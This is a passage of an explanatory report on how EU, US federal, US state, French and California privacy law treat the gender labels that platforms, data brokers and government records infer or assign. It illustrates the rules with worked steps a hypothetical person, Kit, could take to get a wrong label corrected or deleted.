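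Article 27 of the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms, requires platforms to disclose the main parameters of their recommender systems and any options for changing them. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues think this should include how gender inference operates. Platforms may read the article more narrowly and leave gender out if they do not treat it as a main parameter. Under this reading, a platform whose recommender learned gendered tastes from viewing history, without a gender field, would have nothing to disclose about gender.

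Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling, such as a feed in date order. This version does not use a guessed gender or the patterns in behaviour that can indicate gender, but users have to choose it and give up personalisation altogether. The platform can still keep the guessed gender for advertising.

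Article 26 bans platforms from showing ads based on profiling that uses the GDPR's specially protected categories of data. Gender is not one of those categories, so advertisers may still target adults as men or women. The ban could cover ads for chest binders or hormone treatment, like those a participant in Wu and colleagues' study saw, if the platform showed them because it had profiled the user's health data. The user would have trouble proving this, since an ad system can reach the same person through a general prediction of who will click. Another article protects trans teenagers better by banning all ads based on profiling to users the platform knows with reasonable certainty are minors.

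EU institutions are still negotiating changes to these rights. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reported in October 2026 that member states had agreed to keep the GDPR's definition of personal data, rejecting a Commission proposal to exclude some data that could identify a person. The narrower definition could have left people without GDPR rights over gender labels attached to coded browser IDs. The European Parliament had not yet agreed on its position. According to Mondaq, the Commission also wanted to let companies refuse access requests from people who abuse their rights for purposes other than protecting their data, which could give data brokers another reason to refuse requests.

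### State privacy laws in the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. At least five states list a person's status as transgender or nonbinary as sensitive data: Connecticut, Delaware, Maryland, New Jersey and Oregon. Connecticut's addition took effect in July 2026.

In Connecticut, Delaware, New Jersey and Oregon, a company must get consent before it uses such data. Consent must be clear, specific and informed, so accepting general terms of use is not enough. Maryland bans the sale of sensitive data, even with consent, and allows a company to collect it only where strictly necessary for a product or service that the person asked for.

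A plain "M" or "F" probably isn't covered by any of the five lists, because it doesn't show that a person is trans or nonbinary. The laws therefore treat the label that misgenders Kit as ordinary data, and would treat a correct "nonbinary" label as sensitive. This makes some sense, since the correct label is more dangerous if misused. But it also gives companies a reason to keep only two categories, because adding a third would require consent.

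The case is harder when a file contains both an old "M" and a current "F" for the same person. The combination may reveal that she is trans, and the laws cover data that reveal trans status. A company could reply that the mismatch is probably a mistake, since most mismatches are. No court seems to have ruled on this.

People in these states can also ask to see, correct or delete their data, and can opt out of its sale and of targeted advertising. Oregon's right to deletion expressly includes data that a company derived, so it covers an inferred gender. None of the five laws lets people sue a company for breaking it, so only state officials can enforce them. The laws also exempt information that governments lawfully make public.

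### How the law itself produces binary labels

The exemption for public records matters because those records are a source of binary labels. Waldman (2023), in *Gender Data in the Automated Administrative State*, explains how US law puts them there. Statutes require agencies to collect sex or gender, often without defining it, and the officials who design the forms mostly offer two options. Agreements between agencies and between states require them to share the data in a common format, so an agency whose own form has three options must still use the common two when it exchanges records.

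Waldman argues that laws requiring data collection and encouraging automation are part of the reason automated systems do harm. This challenges the common view that the harm occurs because the law has not caught up with these systems. He writes about governments rather than advertisers, but his examples include voter registration and professional licences, and brokers use both kinds of record.

One of his cases shows how a single outdated label can cause harm even when the others are correct. Toby P., a trans man in Colorado, was injured at work, and his employer ticked "Female" on the compensation form because that was in his personnel file. Toby says the state's fraud-detection system denied his claim because the form didn't match other state databases, where he was male. Such systems do check for mismatches between files. After seven months, 25 phone calls and 16 refiled forms, he still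 had not received any compensation.

Executive Order 14168, issued in January 2025, defines sex as an "immutable biological classification as either male or female" and tells agencies to use sex instead of gender identity. Federal forms that ask for sex may list only those two answers and may not ask about gender identity. The Social Security Administration soon stopped changing the sex marker in people's records. The order also led to the passport policy that the Supreme Court allowed to take effect, and to the loss of many of the survey questions that researchers use to count trans people.

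The order does not govern state records or private companies. More than 20 states offered an "X" on driving licences when the order was issued, and shops may still choose which gender options to offer customers. But the order makes conflicts like Toby's more likely, because a trans person's federal and state records can now disagree with no way to reconcile them. It also weakens any right to correct federal records, because a trans woman's "M" is accurate if the field means sex at birth. The Kúria used the same reasoning in Hungary.

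### What Kit could do in France

Suppose Kit lives in Lyon, and a broker has guessed "F" from the old first name on Kit's supermarket card.

1. Kit asks the supermarket for a copy of their data and the names of everyone who received them. The supermarket has a month to answer, or up to three for a complicated request, and cannot normally charge. In a 2023 case about Austria's postal service, the Court of Justice held that companies must usually name the actual recipients if asked. If the supermarket says only "marketing partners", Kit has to press it or complain.
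2. Kit sends the same request to the first broker, which must also say where the data came from. It may ask for proof of identity if it has reasonable doubts, so Kit may have to reveal both names to someone who knew only one.
3. Kit objects to marketing and asks the broker to delete the label. The broker must stop using it for marketing and delete it unless one of the GDPR's exceptions applies, then tell the retailer and the second broker. If it calls that a disproportionate effort, Kit can demand the list of recipients and write to each. A trans woman could ask for a correction to "F" instead.
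4. If a company refuses, Kit complains to the CNIL, and can challenge the CNIL's refusal before the Conseil d'État.

Kit should make the requests before complaining. The Conseil d'État explained in *Association Mousse* that the CNIL has broad discretion over complaints in general, but that judges fully review its decisions on complaints about the complainant's own rights, such as access or correction.

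This route is slow. The CNIL closed Mousse's complaint in March 2021, and the judges did not annul that decision until July 2025. They declined to order a fine and sent the complaint back to the CNIL. Under pressure from the case, SNCF Connect told the court that it would stop collecting titles completely by November 2025. But Mousse is an association with lawyers, and it knew which company to complain about. Kit may never hear of the third company that bought the label, and a company that attached "F" only to a browser code may say that it cannot identify Kit.

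### What Kit could do in California

California's Delete Act, passed in 2023, lets residents ask all registered data brokers to delete their data with a single request. The state's platform for these requests, DROP (Delete Request and Opt-out Platform), opened in January 2026. Since August 1, 2026, brokers have had to check it at least every 45 days and process new requests within another 45 days, so a request may not take effect for about 90 days. A broker that ignores a request faces a fine of $200 per day.

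1. Kit proves that they live in California and enters details such as their name, date of birth, postcode, email addresses and phone numbers. Brokers compare these with their files. Kit's current name will not match a file under the old one, so the email address on the loyalty card matters most.
2. Each broker that finds a match must delete Kit's data, including inferences, and keep deleting new data that arrive later. This fixes a weakness in one-off requests, where the "F" comes back with the next purchased list.
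3. Kit writes to the supermarket and the platforms separately, because the Delete Act covers only data brokers. Under the California Consumer Privacy Act, Kit can ask them for the data they hold. California's attorney general concluded in 2022 that this includes inferences, even those a company drew from public information.
4. Kit asks them to correct the label. A company may ask for documents, but if it did not get the information from Kit and has nothing to support it, Kit's word may be enough. It may also delete the label instead, which would suit Kit well.
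5. Kit opts out of the sale and sharing of their data, which a browser signal called Global Privacy Control can do automatically on each site.

The California route is better than the French one for reaching brokers Kit doesn't know about, because Kit doesn't have to name them. It doesn't work on brokers that haven't registered, and it doesn't cover data that falls under federal credit-reporting law or was copied from public records. A broker may therefore be able to keep an "F" it copied from a public file, but it has to delete one it guessed from a name.

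The state's ordinary right to deletion covers only data that a business collected from the consumer, so a platform could argue that its own guess is not included. Kit would then have to rely on the right to correction. For a wrong label, Kit can complain to CalPrivacy or the attorney general but cannot sue under the privacy act, which allows private lawsuits only over certain data breaches.

Deletion also has a drawback for some people. A trans woman who deletes a wrong "M" from every broker may get a new label within weeks from a platform that uses her browsing, and DROP doesn't let her specify the correct label.
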